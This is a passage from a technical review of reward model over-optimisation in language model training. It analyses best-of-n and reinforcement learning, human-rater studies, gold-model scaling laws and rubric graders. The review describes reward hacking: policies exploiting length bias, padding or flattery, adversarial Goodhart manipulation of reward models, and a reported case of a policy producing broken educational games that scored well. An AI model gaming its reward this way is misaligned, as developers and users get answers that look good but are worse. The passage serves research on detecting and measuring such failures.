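Best-of-n can only choose among answers the starting model writes, but reinforcement learning changes what the policy writes, so it can make a rare reward model error common. Suppose one answer in 10,000 contains a hack that earns five extra points. Best-of-16 would encounter it on about 0.16% of prompts. With β at 0.5, the ideal policy would multiply the hack's relative probability by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and use it in 69% of answers. In actual training, each success also makes similar answers more likely, including some the starting model would almost never have written.

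Gao and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen. In the first, causal Goodhart, the reward model has learned to reward a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. For example, if informative answers tend to be long, the reward model may reward length, and the policy then writes longer answers that are no better. In the second, adversarial Goodhart, the policy manipulates the reward model. They thought their own models were too weak to do this and warned that their results might not apply to models that can.

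A KL limit doesn't necessarily favour quality over hacking. Kwa and colleagues describe a policy that can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it hacks, and how extreme its hacks are. When its reward is already high, giving up some quality to make the hacks more extreme reduces its reward less than hacking less often would.

Search does not always succeed, however. Kwa and colleagues also ran an automated search for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary text, but it was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add over 13 nats of divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02 points. Best-of-n sampling reaches that much divergence only when n is above a million. The search was not restricted to fluent text, where a policy does most of its exploring, so the result is little evidence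 about hacks such as padding or flattery.

If policies learn hacks, the reward model's errors on their top answers are the ones the policies can trigger reliably, not a random sample. Auditing the starting model's best answers would then miss many of these errors.

### How much weight the top answers carry

Zhang and colleagues' first theorem shows how much an error matters at each point in the score range. Rank the starting model's answers to a prompt by true quality, from 0 to 1, and rank them again by score. An answer of quality rank v gets score rank u = f(v), and a perfect reward model has f(v) = v. The score itself is taken to equal the rank u. Since the ideal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(u/β), its answers have score ranks with density

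w(u) = exp(u/β) / (β(exp(1/β) − 1))

The share of the policy's answers that come from the top tenth by score is the integral of w from 0.9 to 1. At β = 0.1 it is (e¹⁰ − e⁹)/(e¹⁰ − 1), or about 63%. The KL divergence depends only on β, whatever mistakes the reward model makes, because f reorders the answers without changing the distribution of scores. It is about 1.3 nats at β = 0.1 and 2.9 at β = 0.02, roughly the same as best-of-9 and best-of-49. The average quality rank of the policy's answers is

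∫ f⁻¹(u) w(u) du

This is also the policy's win rate, the chance that one of its answers beats a random answer from the starting model.

The formula supports the first premise of the case for tail audits, at least for ideal policies. The degree of concentration depends on how scores are distributed. If they follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and β is 0.5, the policy draws 76% of its answers from the starting model's top tenth and 37% from its top 1%. With a pass/fail verifier, training multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor, so it concentrates on the accepted answers as a group.

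Zhang and colleagues go further and conclude that over-optimisation comes mainly from failing to tell excellent answers from great ones. But putting different mistakes into their formula shows that confusing the two does surprisingly little harm.

| How the reward model ranks answers | Win rate at β = 0.1 | Win rate at β = 0.02 | Limit as β falls to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 0.900 | 0.980 | 1 |
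| Worst 10% in reverse order | 0.900 | 0.980 | 1 |
| Best 10% in reverse order | 0.890 | 0.919 | 0.900 |
| Best 10% correct, all others in reverse order | 0.642 | 0.974 | 1 |
| Worst 1% placed above everything else | 0.815 | 0.597 | 0.01 |

Mistakes at the bottom of the ranking hardly matter, as the theorem implies. But reversing the order of the best 10% lowers the win rate by only one point at β = 0.1 and six points at β = 0.02. The loss cannot exceed ten points, because the policy still ends up at the 90th percentile of quality. Its win rate peaks at about 0.925 before then, so this is mild over-optimisation.

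Placing the worst 1% of answers at the top does far more damage, with a loss of 38 points at β = 0.02. The severe losses come from bad answers with top scores, so an audit should first check whether the top answers are good. Their exact order matters most to a developer trying to gain the last few points.

The theorem assumes that an answer's score depends only on its true quality, so two equally good answers always get the same score. This rules out noise and any preference for long answers. The averaging step still holds without this assumption if we replace f⁻¹(u) with the average quality of answers at score rank u, the same curve that Gui and colleagues used. Noise flattens that curve, and a hack can lower its top end to any level.

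In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) lets the reward include a spurious component, which tilts the policy towards the spurious feature as well as towards quality. At β = 0.1, a feature that adds 0.3 to the score multiplies an answer's relative probability by e³, or about 20, even if it adds nothing to quality.

### When more optimisation lowers quality

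The shape of the same curve determines whether a developer can sample too many answers. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, define the hacking threshold as the point beyond which further optimisation raises the score but lowers true quality. They argue that, for best-of-n and some related methods, average quality can change in only four ways as n grows: it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall (which they call reward hacking), or fall and then rise (reward grokking).

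The effect of drawing more samples in best-of-n depends on how quality changes with score at the two ends of the score range. If quality rises with score at the bottom and falls at the top, more samples will first help and then hurt. If it rises at both ends, more samples should always help. On this account, the slope at the very top determines whether quality eventually falls, so it is worth measuring.

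Khalaf and colleagues state their theorem for any bounded measure of quality, but that is too general. Suppose an answer's quality equals its score rank up to the 99th percentile, is zero from there to the 99.99th, and is perfect above that. The average quality of best-of-n then rises to 0.81 at n = 10, drops to about 0.06 at n = 500 and climbs back to 0.63 at n = 10,000. It changes direction twice, but the theorem allows at most one change. Their proof applies a result about a fixed curve to one that changes with n. The conclusion does hold if quality plotted against score changes direction at most once. A developer who doesn't know whether this condition is met has to check the range of scores that the planned n will reach, because the slope at the extreme top may be misleading.

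The same team tested what happens when the errors lie only at the top. They generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and made the score equal to true quality, except in a top group where higher scores meant lower quality. Quality under best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased. With only the top 5% affected, a softer rule that sometimes passes over the highest score achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n from around n = 50. Because the researchers chose where to put the errors, the test shows the harm such errors can do but not how common they are.

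### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

All these calculations describe policies that have finished optimising, but real training may never get that far. Policy-gradient training learns from the differences between scores, so the gradient almost vanishes when those differences are small. Razin and colleagues proved that nearly equal scores can make training arbitrarily slow, even with a perfectly accurate reward model.

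To test this, they took the reward that stood in for the truth, squeezed its scores together without changing their order, and used it to train a 2.8-billion-parameter language model. True reward rose more slowly than it did with reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's answer pairs correctly. Across the rewards they compared, improvement after one pass through the prompts correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. The second correlation is negative partly because they included the squeezed reward, which they designed to be accurate but to improve the policy slowly.

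Accuracy mattered more as training continued. With the imperfect reward models, true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. A perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-n, but when training a policy, correcting the order of the top answers may achieve little if their scores remain almost equal.

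## Measurements with human raters

If reward models' errors are concentrated among the highest-scoring answers, people should disagree with the models more often there. Most studies with human raters date from 2020 to 2023 and used learned preference models that are now several generations old. In these studies, people liked the answers produced by moderate optimisation and disliked those produced by extreme optimisation. Reward models also matched people's choices less often on better answers. But neither these studies nor the newer ones described here compared high-scoring pairs with mid-range pairs that had the same score gap, so they can't show whether the fall in accuracy goes beyond range restriction, the drop that comes from comparing answers with similar scores.

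### Accuracy on better answers

Bai and colleagues came closest to a direct test in 2022. They took pairs of answers that crowdworkers had judged, kept only those in which both answers scored above a threshold, and found that the reward models' accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. To compare several models this way, they first shifted each model's scores so that all had the same average on a common set of answers. The test did not separate range restriction from the team's other two explanations for the drop, harder judgments and scarce training data.

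They also measured accuracy separately for each source of answers. Their final reward model, trained on all their data, matched the crowdworkers' choices on 74% of test pairs from the starting model, 70% of pairs from best-of-n sampling, and 67% of pairs from policies trained with RLHF. The reward model's scores for the answers rose in the same order. The fall in accuracy from 74% to 67% is probably too large to be chance. It is about four times its standard error if the team tested on 5% of the helpfulness comparisons from each source, as in their standard split.

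The reward model was less accurate on best-of-n answers than on the starting model's answers, and a shortage of training data is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The team had 52,000 helpfulness comparisons from best-of-n sampling and 44,000 from the starting model.

Range restriction, however, could account for the entire fall in accuracy. If the reward model is perfectly calibrated and score gaps are normally distributed around zero, its accuracy is 74% when the gaps have a standard deviation of about 1.55 points and 67% when the standard deviation is about 0.97. So a calibrated reward model would lose seven percentage points of accuracy if the gaps between the trained policies' answers were a little over a third smaller. That is plausible because RLHF makes a policy's answers less varied, as Bai and colleagues point out. They tried to counter this by collecting answers from several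 versions of the policy at once.

Changes in the raters could matter too, because the pool of crowdworkers changed during the project and the team suspected that its quality improved. Only the worker having the conversation voted on each pair, so the data do not show how often a second worker would have agreed, or whether agreement fell as the answers improved.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier OpenAI paper that trained models to summarise Reddit posts, reports a similar result. Its reward models agreed with raters on 62% of pairs in which both summaries came from policies trained on human feedback. ROUGE, a measure of word overlap, agreed with raters about 57% of the time on summaries by models that had only learned to imitate human-written ones, but about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries by the policies trained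 on human feedback. ROUGE played no part in training those policies, so they had not learned to exploit it, and the drop must have another cause. The better summaries may have been harder to rank, which could also have lowered the reward models' accuracy.

An accuracy of 62% or 67% should be judged against how often raters agree with each other. When Stiennon and colleagues tested their larger reward model on summaries of news articles, which it had not trained on, it agreed with raters 66.5% of the time, while two raters agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. On that task, the reward model predicted a rater's choice almost as well as another rater did. The team did not compare the 62% with a similar rate of agreement between raters, so range restriction or noisy raters could still explain that figure.

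Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) reports reward model accuracy by how strongly the rater preferred one answer, using test sets of 1,000 comparisons from each batch of annotations. It argues that accuracy on clearly different answers matters most for improving the chat model. If this is right, mistakes between two excellent answers of nearly equal quality do little harm, and a fall in accuracy at the top may matter less than it seems to. Some errors at the top would still matter, because raters would strongly prefer a good answer to a hack with the same score. A rater can also have a strong preference between two low-scoring answers or two high-scoring ones, so splitting pairs by strength of preference can't detect a decline at the top or rule out range restriction.

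### Whether scores predict votes

Calibration tests can avoid range restriction because they check accuracy separately at each score gap between two answers. Bai and colleagues set aside 35% of their data so that such a test would have good statistics. Reward models trained only on helpfulness were very well calibrated. Those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly under-confident, meaning that crowdworkers preferred the higher-scoring answer a little more often than the score gap predicted.

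This is good evidence that the scores were reliable on typical pairs. But the test pooled pairs from every score level, so a failure confined to the highest scores would barely have changed the result. The researchers later cite the same plot as evidence that calibration gets worse at higher scores. The plot can't show that, because it sorts pairs by the gap between their two scores, which can be small whether both answers are excellent or terrible.

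Researchers could check this without collecting new votes. Anthropic has published its helpfulness comparisons, so a researcher could train a reward model on some of them and compare high-scoring pairs with mid-range pairs that have the same score gap. However, the result would apply to the language models of 2022, and current policies may have learned other ways to earn high scores.

The team compared predicted with actual preferences as training pushed scores up. They saved copies of the policy during training and had crowdworkers chat with two copies at a time, choosing between their answers at each turn. They used these choices to calculate Elo scores, the ratings used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. One point of reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points. The policy's Elo scores improved substantially during training, but much less than the reward model had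 predicted.

Much of the shortfall came from a change of prompts. During training, the policy wrote a single answer at the end of a conversation that other models had produced. In the crowdworkers' tests, the copies of the policy being compared had also written the earlier replies. When the researchers used the reward model to score the answers from those conversations, the predicted improvement was considerably closer to the crowdworkers' judgment. A gap remained, and it was about the same whether they used the reward model's average scores or counted which answer it scored higher in each pair.

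Even a perfectly calibrated reward model could produce a gap, so the remaining gap is not necessarily a sign of miscalibration. Suppose the trained policy's answers score one point higher than the starting model's on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across pairs.

| Method | Share of pairs won by the trained policy | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|
| Convert the average score difference | 73% | 174 |
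| Count the pairs in which the reward model prefers it | 75% | 189 |
| Count the votes of raters who follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly | 67% | 124 |

The average score difference overstates the lead because a large advantage on one pair can't make up for a deficit on another. Increasing a lead from three points to five adds only about four percentage points to the chance of winning, whereas changing a one-point lead to a one-point deficit subtracts 46. Counting the reward model's choices also overstates the lead, because the reward model always picks the higher-scoring answer, even when the formula predicts that 45% of raters will pick the other one. Only a gap larger than these effects would be evidence that the reward model had become less reliable, and the researchers did not check whether the gap was that large.

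Crowdworker tests are slow and expensive, so the team also tried a method that needs no new votes. They split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained policies against one reward model and scored the answers with both. The two sets of scores were close at first, but they diverged after about 150,000 training samples, with the reward model used for training giving the higher average. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

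This result does not depend on ranking answers within a narrow range, so range restriction can't explain it. Training inflated the score beyond what a second reward model would support, as the optimizer's curse predicts. No person judged the answers, so the result doesn't show that they got worse, only that the score overstated the improvement. The method also misses any mistake that both reward models share, such as one learned from the crowdworkers, so the researchers call the experiments inconclusive.

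Reward models can also consistently overrate some language models' answers. *CHARM* (2025) finds this bias by comparing the win rates that reward models predict with human preferences. It corrects the bias using scores from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. A correction fitted with only two language models also improved agreement with people on two others.

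These results group answers by the model that wrote them, not by score, so they don't test whether errors are more common among the highest-scoring answers. They suggest that a reward model can give extra score to a policy's usual style. An audit that compared that policy's answers only with each other would miss this.

### What people prefer as optimisation increases

Other studies vary the amount of optimisation and have people judge whether the answers improve, to test whether a high score still means a good answer. Raters usually compare the optimised answers with ordinary ones or with a fixed reference, so the comparison covers more than a narrow band of high scores.

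Bai and colleagues used best-of-n sampling with n at 1, 4, 16 and 64, using a language model and a reward model with 52 billion parameters each. Crowdworkers preferred the answers chosen with larger n, all the way up to 64. With n at 64, about half of the chosen answers come from the top 1% by score, compared with 15% when n is 16. If the top 1% had been full of bad answers, crowdworkers should have noticed the difference.

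This result is good evidence against severe and common errors in the top percentile, at least errors that crowdworkers could see. It is weaker evidence about rarer errors. Only about 6% of best-of-64 answers come from the top 0.1%, so hacks confined to that group would have had little effect on the overall preference. The experiment also doesn't show whether the reward model could rank the answers within the top 1%.

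OpenAI found a similar benefit in a model that searched the web to answer questions. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) started with a 175-billion-parameter model trained to imitate people using a text-based browser. Raters preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time, the rate the Bradley-Terry formula predicts for a score gap of about 0.75 points. Raters also preferred the best-of-64 answers to those of the people who had demonstrated the task 56% of the time, counting each tie as half a win.

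The researchers had also trained a second reward model on separate data, and its scores predicted raters' preferences for best-of-n answers well. They had not used this model to select the answers, so the selection had not inflated its scores in the same way. Its accuracy suggests that the two models shared few errors that best-of-n could exploit, but it doesn't prove that the scores used for selection were equally reliable.

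Reinforcement learning against the same reward model helped less. Raters preferred the resulting policy to the starting model only 58% of the time, and combining reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling added little benefit over best-of-n alone. The researchers trusted their second reward model's predictions only for policies trained without reinforcement learning. One of their explanations for best-of-n's better results is that most of the reward model's training data came from imitation and best-of-n sampling, which may have made the reward model harder for best-of-n to over-optimise.

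It is unclear how much of the difference between 68% and 58% came from errors in the reward model's scores, because the two methods differed in other ways. Best-of-64 could visit many more websites and use what it found to pick an answer. It also needed less tuning than reinforcement learning and used far more computation for each question. Range restriction does not explain the difference, since raters compared both methods with the starting model.

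Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisation policies against an earlier version of their reward model, varying the KL penalty to change the amount of optimisation. Raters compared each policy's summaries with ones that Reddit users had written for their own posts. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, raters preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually their actual preference fell as the predicted preference rose.

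Range restriction can weaken the relation between scores and preferences within a group of similar answers, but it can't make people like a policy less when they compare it with a fixed reference. This reversal is therefore the clearest human evidence that very high scores can go to bad answers.

However, the reversal came from a demanding test. The researchers published samples from a policy with a KL divergence of 250 nats from its starting model. The summaries had at most 48 tokens (words or parts of words), so the policy had moved more than five nats per token. Anthropic's policies typically stayed below 100 nats in total, on answers of up to 128 tokens, and best-of-64 can move at most about 3.2 nats in total. OpenAI's final policies, trained less aggressively and with a later reward model, were much better. Raters preferred the larger policy's summaries to the reference summaries about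 70% of the time.

Length accounted for part of that success, and the researchers showed that the reward model overvalued it. They asked raters to improve summaries with minimal edits, then tested whether the reward model and a separate group of people preferred the edited versions. The larger reward model preferred them 82.8% of the time, and people did 84.1% of the time. When the edits made the summary shorter, those rates fell to 62.6% for the model and 76.4% for people.

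A policy can exploit a bias like this by writing more. The trained policies learned to write longer summaries, and adjusting for length lowered the larger policy's win rate from about 70% to about 65%. Length therefore explains some of the improvement, but most of it remained after the adjustment. The edit test also helps control for range restriction. Both versions of a summary are nearly identical, yet the reward model was almost as accurate as people overall. It was weak on edits in one direction, which suggests a specific error and not just the difficulty of close comparisons.

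The quality of the measure affects how soon more selection starts to do harm. Stiennon and colleagues also compared summaries chosen by ROUGE with those chosen by their reward models, using best-of-n sampling with increasing n. Summaries chosen by ROUGE stopped improving sooner, and at a much lower quality, than those chosen by any of the reward models. A developer therefore can't assume that a safe value of n for one reward model is safe for another.

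*AlpacaFarm* (2023) compares several methods of training on preferences, using both human raters and language models that simulate them. The two kinds of rater ranked the methods almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98. One exception was a seven-billion-parameter policy trained with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Human raters gave it a win rate of 55.1%, slightly ahead of ChatGPT's 52.9%, while the simulated raters put ChatGPT well ahead, by 61.4% to 46.8%.

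The human result suggests that this amount of training had not yet produced answers people disliked. It is less clear that the policy was as good as ChatGPT, and the researchers did not expect a model of its size to be substantially better. The policy may have learned to please this group of raters in ways that the simulated ones did not reward. The figures are averages for whole policies, so they do not show whether the highest-scoring answers were better or worse than the rest.

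Noisy labels may make the decline start at a smaller n. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) describes an *AlpacaFarm* experiment in which a quarter of the labels were noise, roughly matching the disagreement in real annotations. Best-of-n answers got worse when n rose above 16, whereas in Anthropic's study they kept improving up to 64. But random noise at a fixed rate only roughly imitates human disagreement, which is often greater on some kinds of answers than on others. The experiment shows how sensitive best-of-n can be to label quality, but it doesn't directly measure people's preferences among the highest-scoring answers.

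### Newer studies

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, chose 50 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots and gathered 15 answers to each. Twenty-five people rated each answer from 1 to 5. The researchers compared the average ratings with the scores of six leading reward models. The correlation was weaker among answers of similar quality, and also among those that people disagreed about most. They found the same pattern in a second set of 500 pairs, each judged by 25 people.

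The researchers wanted answers of similar quality, so they removed those with unusually high or low ratings. This excluded some of the best answers along with the worst, so the result does not show that reward models struggle with excellent answers.

The filter also restricts the range of ratings. If average ratings follow a normal distribution, the strictest version of the filter keeps about 82% of the answers and cuts the standard deviation of their ratings by 31%. A correlation of 0.5 over all answers would then drop to 0.37, even if the reward models were just as good at judging the remaining answers. The researchers got consistent results with other ways of selecting similar answers, but any method that narrows the range of quality will tend to lower the correlation.

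Selecting disputed answers causes a related problem, because these answers tend to have middling averages. If 25 people give an answer widely different ratings, its average can't be close to 1 or 5. The smallest group, the most disputed 2%, contained only 15 of the 750 answers, so a correlation based on it is very uncertain.

The study does support a narrower concern. The researchers argue that reward models give different scores to answers that people like equally, and that training will then favour one of them for no good reason. This could happen at any score level, so it is not by itself a reason to audit the highest-scoring answers in particular.

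*CogEvol* (2026) reports a large difference between scores and human ratings, but for a different kind of reward. The developers train language models to produce slides and interactive web pages for teaching. The reward for web pages combines grades from models that can read images with an automatic check that operates the page's controls. On 128 pages that a small and a large model produced from eight prompts, the reward averaged 0.54 and the human ratings averaged 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1.

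The developers attribute that difference to the rater's greater use of the low end of the scale. It doesn't show that the best-scoring pages were overrated more than the others. If the reward were 0.29 too high on every page, training would be unaffected, because the training method compares each page with others written for the same prompt. The order of the pages matters more, and the reward and the rater agreed on it fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.749. The developers did not report agreement separately for high-scoring pages, so the study does not rule out range restriction or test whether agreement declines among those pages.

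It does give an example of scores bunching at the maximum. With an earlier set of grading instructions, the grader gave full marks for scientific correctness to 91% of the pages from one model, so a top grade in that category was almost useless for telling which pages were better. After the developers added descriptions of what each grade meant, only 3% got full marks. The reward's rank correlation with the human ratings rose from 0.711 to 0.749.

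The same team also found that a policy had learned to exploit its reward. An earlier version of the reward judged web pages from still images, and the policy began to produce educational games that looked good but didn't work. The team then added the check of the controls and trained again. Human testers found 6 of 24 pages unusable before the change and 3 of 30 after it. The prompts differed between the two rounds, and a drop that small could easily be due to chance. Still, the broken games clearly show bad answers earning high scores, and people could find the fault as soon as they tried to play.

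A reward model does not always overrate the policy trained on it. In *IntelliAsk*, Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to ask questions about research papers, as a reviewer would. Experts gave each question one point for requiring effort, one for citing evidence and one for being grounded in the paper. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these judgments and used it to train the policy. Experts then scored the policy's questions alongside those of other models in a blind test on more than 100 papers.

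| Source of the questions | Experts' average, out of 3 | Reward model's average, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on the reward model | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| OpenAI's o3 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.60 | 0.51 |

The reward model underrated all three models, and it underrated the trained policy by slightly more than the two that had never trained on it. If the policy had learned to exploit the reward model, its score should have been inflated compared with theirs. The comparison is rough, because the experts and the reward model may not have scored the same questions. It also provides little evidence about the highest scores, because the policy averages only 0.55 out of 3 and training has had little chance to expose the reward model's mistakes at the top of the scale.

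## Experiments that replace raters with a stronger model

Measuring how a reward model performs on its highest-scoring answers takes more human judgments than most research teams can afford. Estimating a win rate to within one percentage point takes almost 10,000 votes, and plotting quality against optimisation requires an estimate that precise at every point on the curve. Most researchers therefore use a stronger model as the grader and treat its judgments as the truth for the experiment. In *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 grade 25,600 answers ten times each for $199. At two minutes per answer, a person would need about 850 hours to grade them once.

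These experiments show where a reward model's scores differ from the stronger model's ratings. They are evidence about human judgments only to the extent that those ratings match the ones people would give. A few studies instead use answer keys or simulators, which are more trustworthy but exist only for some tasks.

### The gold model experiments

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., OpenAI, 2022) set the pattern for these experiments. Gao and colleagues used the six-billion-parameter reward model built for InstructGPT as the "gold" model and treated its scores as true quality. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. The team trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

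The gold score rose and then fell, and two formulas described it closely. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold score was

best-of-n: d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β·log d)

Here α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how soon the gains turn into losses. Both depend on the reward model and the method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the peak would come at d = 2 (4 nats), which takes about 150 samples, and the whole gain would be gone at 16 nats, which takes more than 20 million. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), so raising α/β from 2 to 3 moves the peak from about 7 nats to 55.

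The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000. This is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to the results they had already seen.

Larger reward models gave similar early gains but postponed the decline, because β fell smoothly as they grew while α for reinforcement learning hardly changed. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve quality at a given divergence.

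Range restriction can't explain the fall in gold score, because best-of-n can get worse only if some answers that the reward model scores higher are worse than answers it scores lower. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data.

Their formula also gives an estimate of how much fresh labels might help. If a developer covers the same distance d in k rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the gain in gold score is β·d·log k larger than with one round. At the distance where a single round would peak, two rounds would give a 69% larger gain. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, which the team did not test.

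One of the prompts is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 answers, a reward model with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", which the gold model graded 0.48. From 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which the gold model graded −0.34. From 30,000, it picked a pothole, which the gold model graded 0.55, higher than the sponge. So the gold model, which stands in for the raters, also made a mistake when it graded a very heavily selected answer.

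Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with newer models: a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. They found that the gain grows roughly with

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the KL budget. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. In this simple form it implies that extra data raises the ceiling slowly. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by about a quarter. With 300,000 comparisons, log M is 12.6, so a budget far above 12.6 nats would add little and risk over-optimisation.

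The theory behind this formula assumes that whoever picks the pairs to label knows nothing about the quality of the answers. A tail audit breaks that assumption because it picks answers by score, so the slow growth doesn't show that labels on the highest-scoring answers would be equally slow to help.

### Grading the top fraction of answers

Chen and colleagues designed a measure specifically for high-scoring answers, called RETA, for "reliability at η". For each prompt, they take the fraction η of answers that the reward model scores highest and divide their average grade by the average grade of all the answers:

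RETA(η) = average grade of the top η ÷ average grade overall

They then average this over prompts. A value of 1 means the reward model does no better than a random pick. If higher scores always went with better answers, RETA would never fall as η shrinks. A fall means the highest-scoring answers are worse than those with slightly lower scores, although they may still be better than average.

The team chose 100 varied prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness test set, sampled 256 answers to each from Llama-2-7B-Chat, and used GPT-4 as the grader. They tested ten learned reward models, half of which they had trained. Some, such as Starling-7B, kept doing well as η shrank, but Deberta-0.3B, Ziya-7B and RM5H-7B did not. RM5H-7B, which averages five outputs, generally did better than a similar model with one output when η was at least 1/32 (eight of the 256 answers), and worse below that. An ensemble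 of three reward models stayed close to the best of the three throughout.

The declines are estimated from few answers. At the smallest values of η, each prompt contributes only one or two, and the estimates become noisier. The team also found that choosing the second-highest-scoring answer gave quite different results from choosing the highest, and took this as a reason to average over a larger group. Averaging makes the measurement steadier, but best-of-n returns only the highest-scoring answer, so a developer who uses it still needs to know how good that answer is.

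The main comparison used η = 1/4, which is a long way from the extreme top.

| Reward model | Accuracy on human-labelled pairs | Accuracy on Llama-2 pairs graded by GPT-4 | RETA at η = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-7B | 70.6% | 77.4% | 1.063 |
| Deberta-0.3B | 71.7% | 76.7% | 1.061 |
| Ziya-7B | 65.7% | 72.0% | 1.039 |
| RAFT-3B | 83.3% | 42.8% | 1.036 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 63.2% | 42.5% | 1.032 |

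Choosing the top quarter of answers by GPT-4's own grades gives a RETA of 1.184, so Starling-7B, the best of the ten reward models, achieved about a third of the possible gain, and RAFT-3B a fifth.

RAFT-3B had by far the highest accuracy on the human-labelled test pairs, with the runner-up at 75.0%. Chen and colleagues suspect that test data leaked into the model's training data. However, the test pairs record crowdworkers' choices between answers from Anthropic's models, while RETA records GPT-4's grades of Llama-2's answers, so RAFT-3B may also have learned the crowdworkers' taste well but be poor at predicting GPT-4's.

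The other results cast doubt on the idea that pairwise accuracy is the wrong measure. Across the ten reward models, RETA has a correlation of only 0.19 with accuracy on the human-labelled pairs, but 0.86 with accuracy on pairs of Llama-2 answers graded by GPT-4. RETA and the second accuracy measure are computed from the same set of grades, and Ziya-7B is an exception, with fair accuracy and a poor RETA. Still, most of the disagreement between accuracy and RETA seems to come from changing the answers and the grader, and a team could avoid much of it by measuring ordinary accuracy on its own policy's answers.

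### Strong and weak pairs under a rubric

Zhang and colleagues report a much larger drop in agreement on good answers for rubric graders. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini checked answers against it. On 1,000 training prompts, the rubric's preferences matched GPT-4.1's own judgment for 66.2% of pairs written by Qwen3-8B-Base, the policy before training, but only 40.3% of pairs written by Qwen3-8B, a much stronger version of the same model.

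GPT-4.1 then refined the rubrics by studying pairs of answers from other models and adding criteria that distinguished the two answers in each pair. Some answers came from a model the researchers considered good and others from one they considered great. Finally, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base on each set of rubrics.

| Rubric | Agreement on strong pairs | Agreement on weak pairs | Win rate on health prompts | HealthBench score |
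|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Refined on one good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| Refined on one great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Refined on four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Refined on four great and diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% | 0.351 |

The win rate is against Qwen3-8B, with GPT-4.1 as judge. HealthBench is a medical benchmark with criteria written by experts.

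The team counted every tie as an error, so a figure of 40.3% doesn't necessarily mean the rubric did worse than guessing. If a share t of pairs tie, and the better answer scores higher in a fraction a of the others, the measured agreement is (1 − t)·a. If weak pairs never tied, and the rubric was equally reliable on strong and weak pairs whenever the scores differed, ties on 39% of the strong pairs would explain the entire drop. The paper doesn't report how many pairs tied, but it gives an example in which two great answers to a medical question both scored 18 out of 20. After refinement added criteria to the rubric, including one for urgent imaging, the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

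Ties do less harm in training than reversed preferences, which train the policy to produce worse answers. The 40.3% doesn't show whether ties or reversals were more common.

The tie rule also makes refinement look better than it is, because any criterion that breaks ties will raise the measured agreement, even if it breaks them at random. Random tie-breaking on 18% of the strong pairs would account for the whole rise from 40.3% to 49.2%.

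The team selected the strong pairs, which the paper calls the "high-reward region", by which model wrote them rather than by their scores. These answers may therefore differ from the policy's own best answers in style as well as quality. This matters less because the trained policies beat Qwen3-8B in up to half of comparisons, so their answers were of roughly that standard. A bigger gap in the evidence is that the team did not measure how often GPT-4.1 would repeat its own choice on these pairs. Two answers from one strong model may be close in quality, which would make the judge's choice noisier, so the highest agreement any rubric could have reached is unknown.

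GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the answers. The researchers chose this setup so that disagreement between writer and judge would not affect their comparison of refinement methods. Using one model for both probably raised agreement on strong and weak pairs alike, in which case it doesn't explain the drop. But it also means that the win rates partly measure how well a rubric conveys GPT-4.1's preferences.

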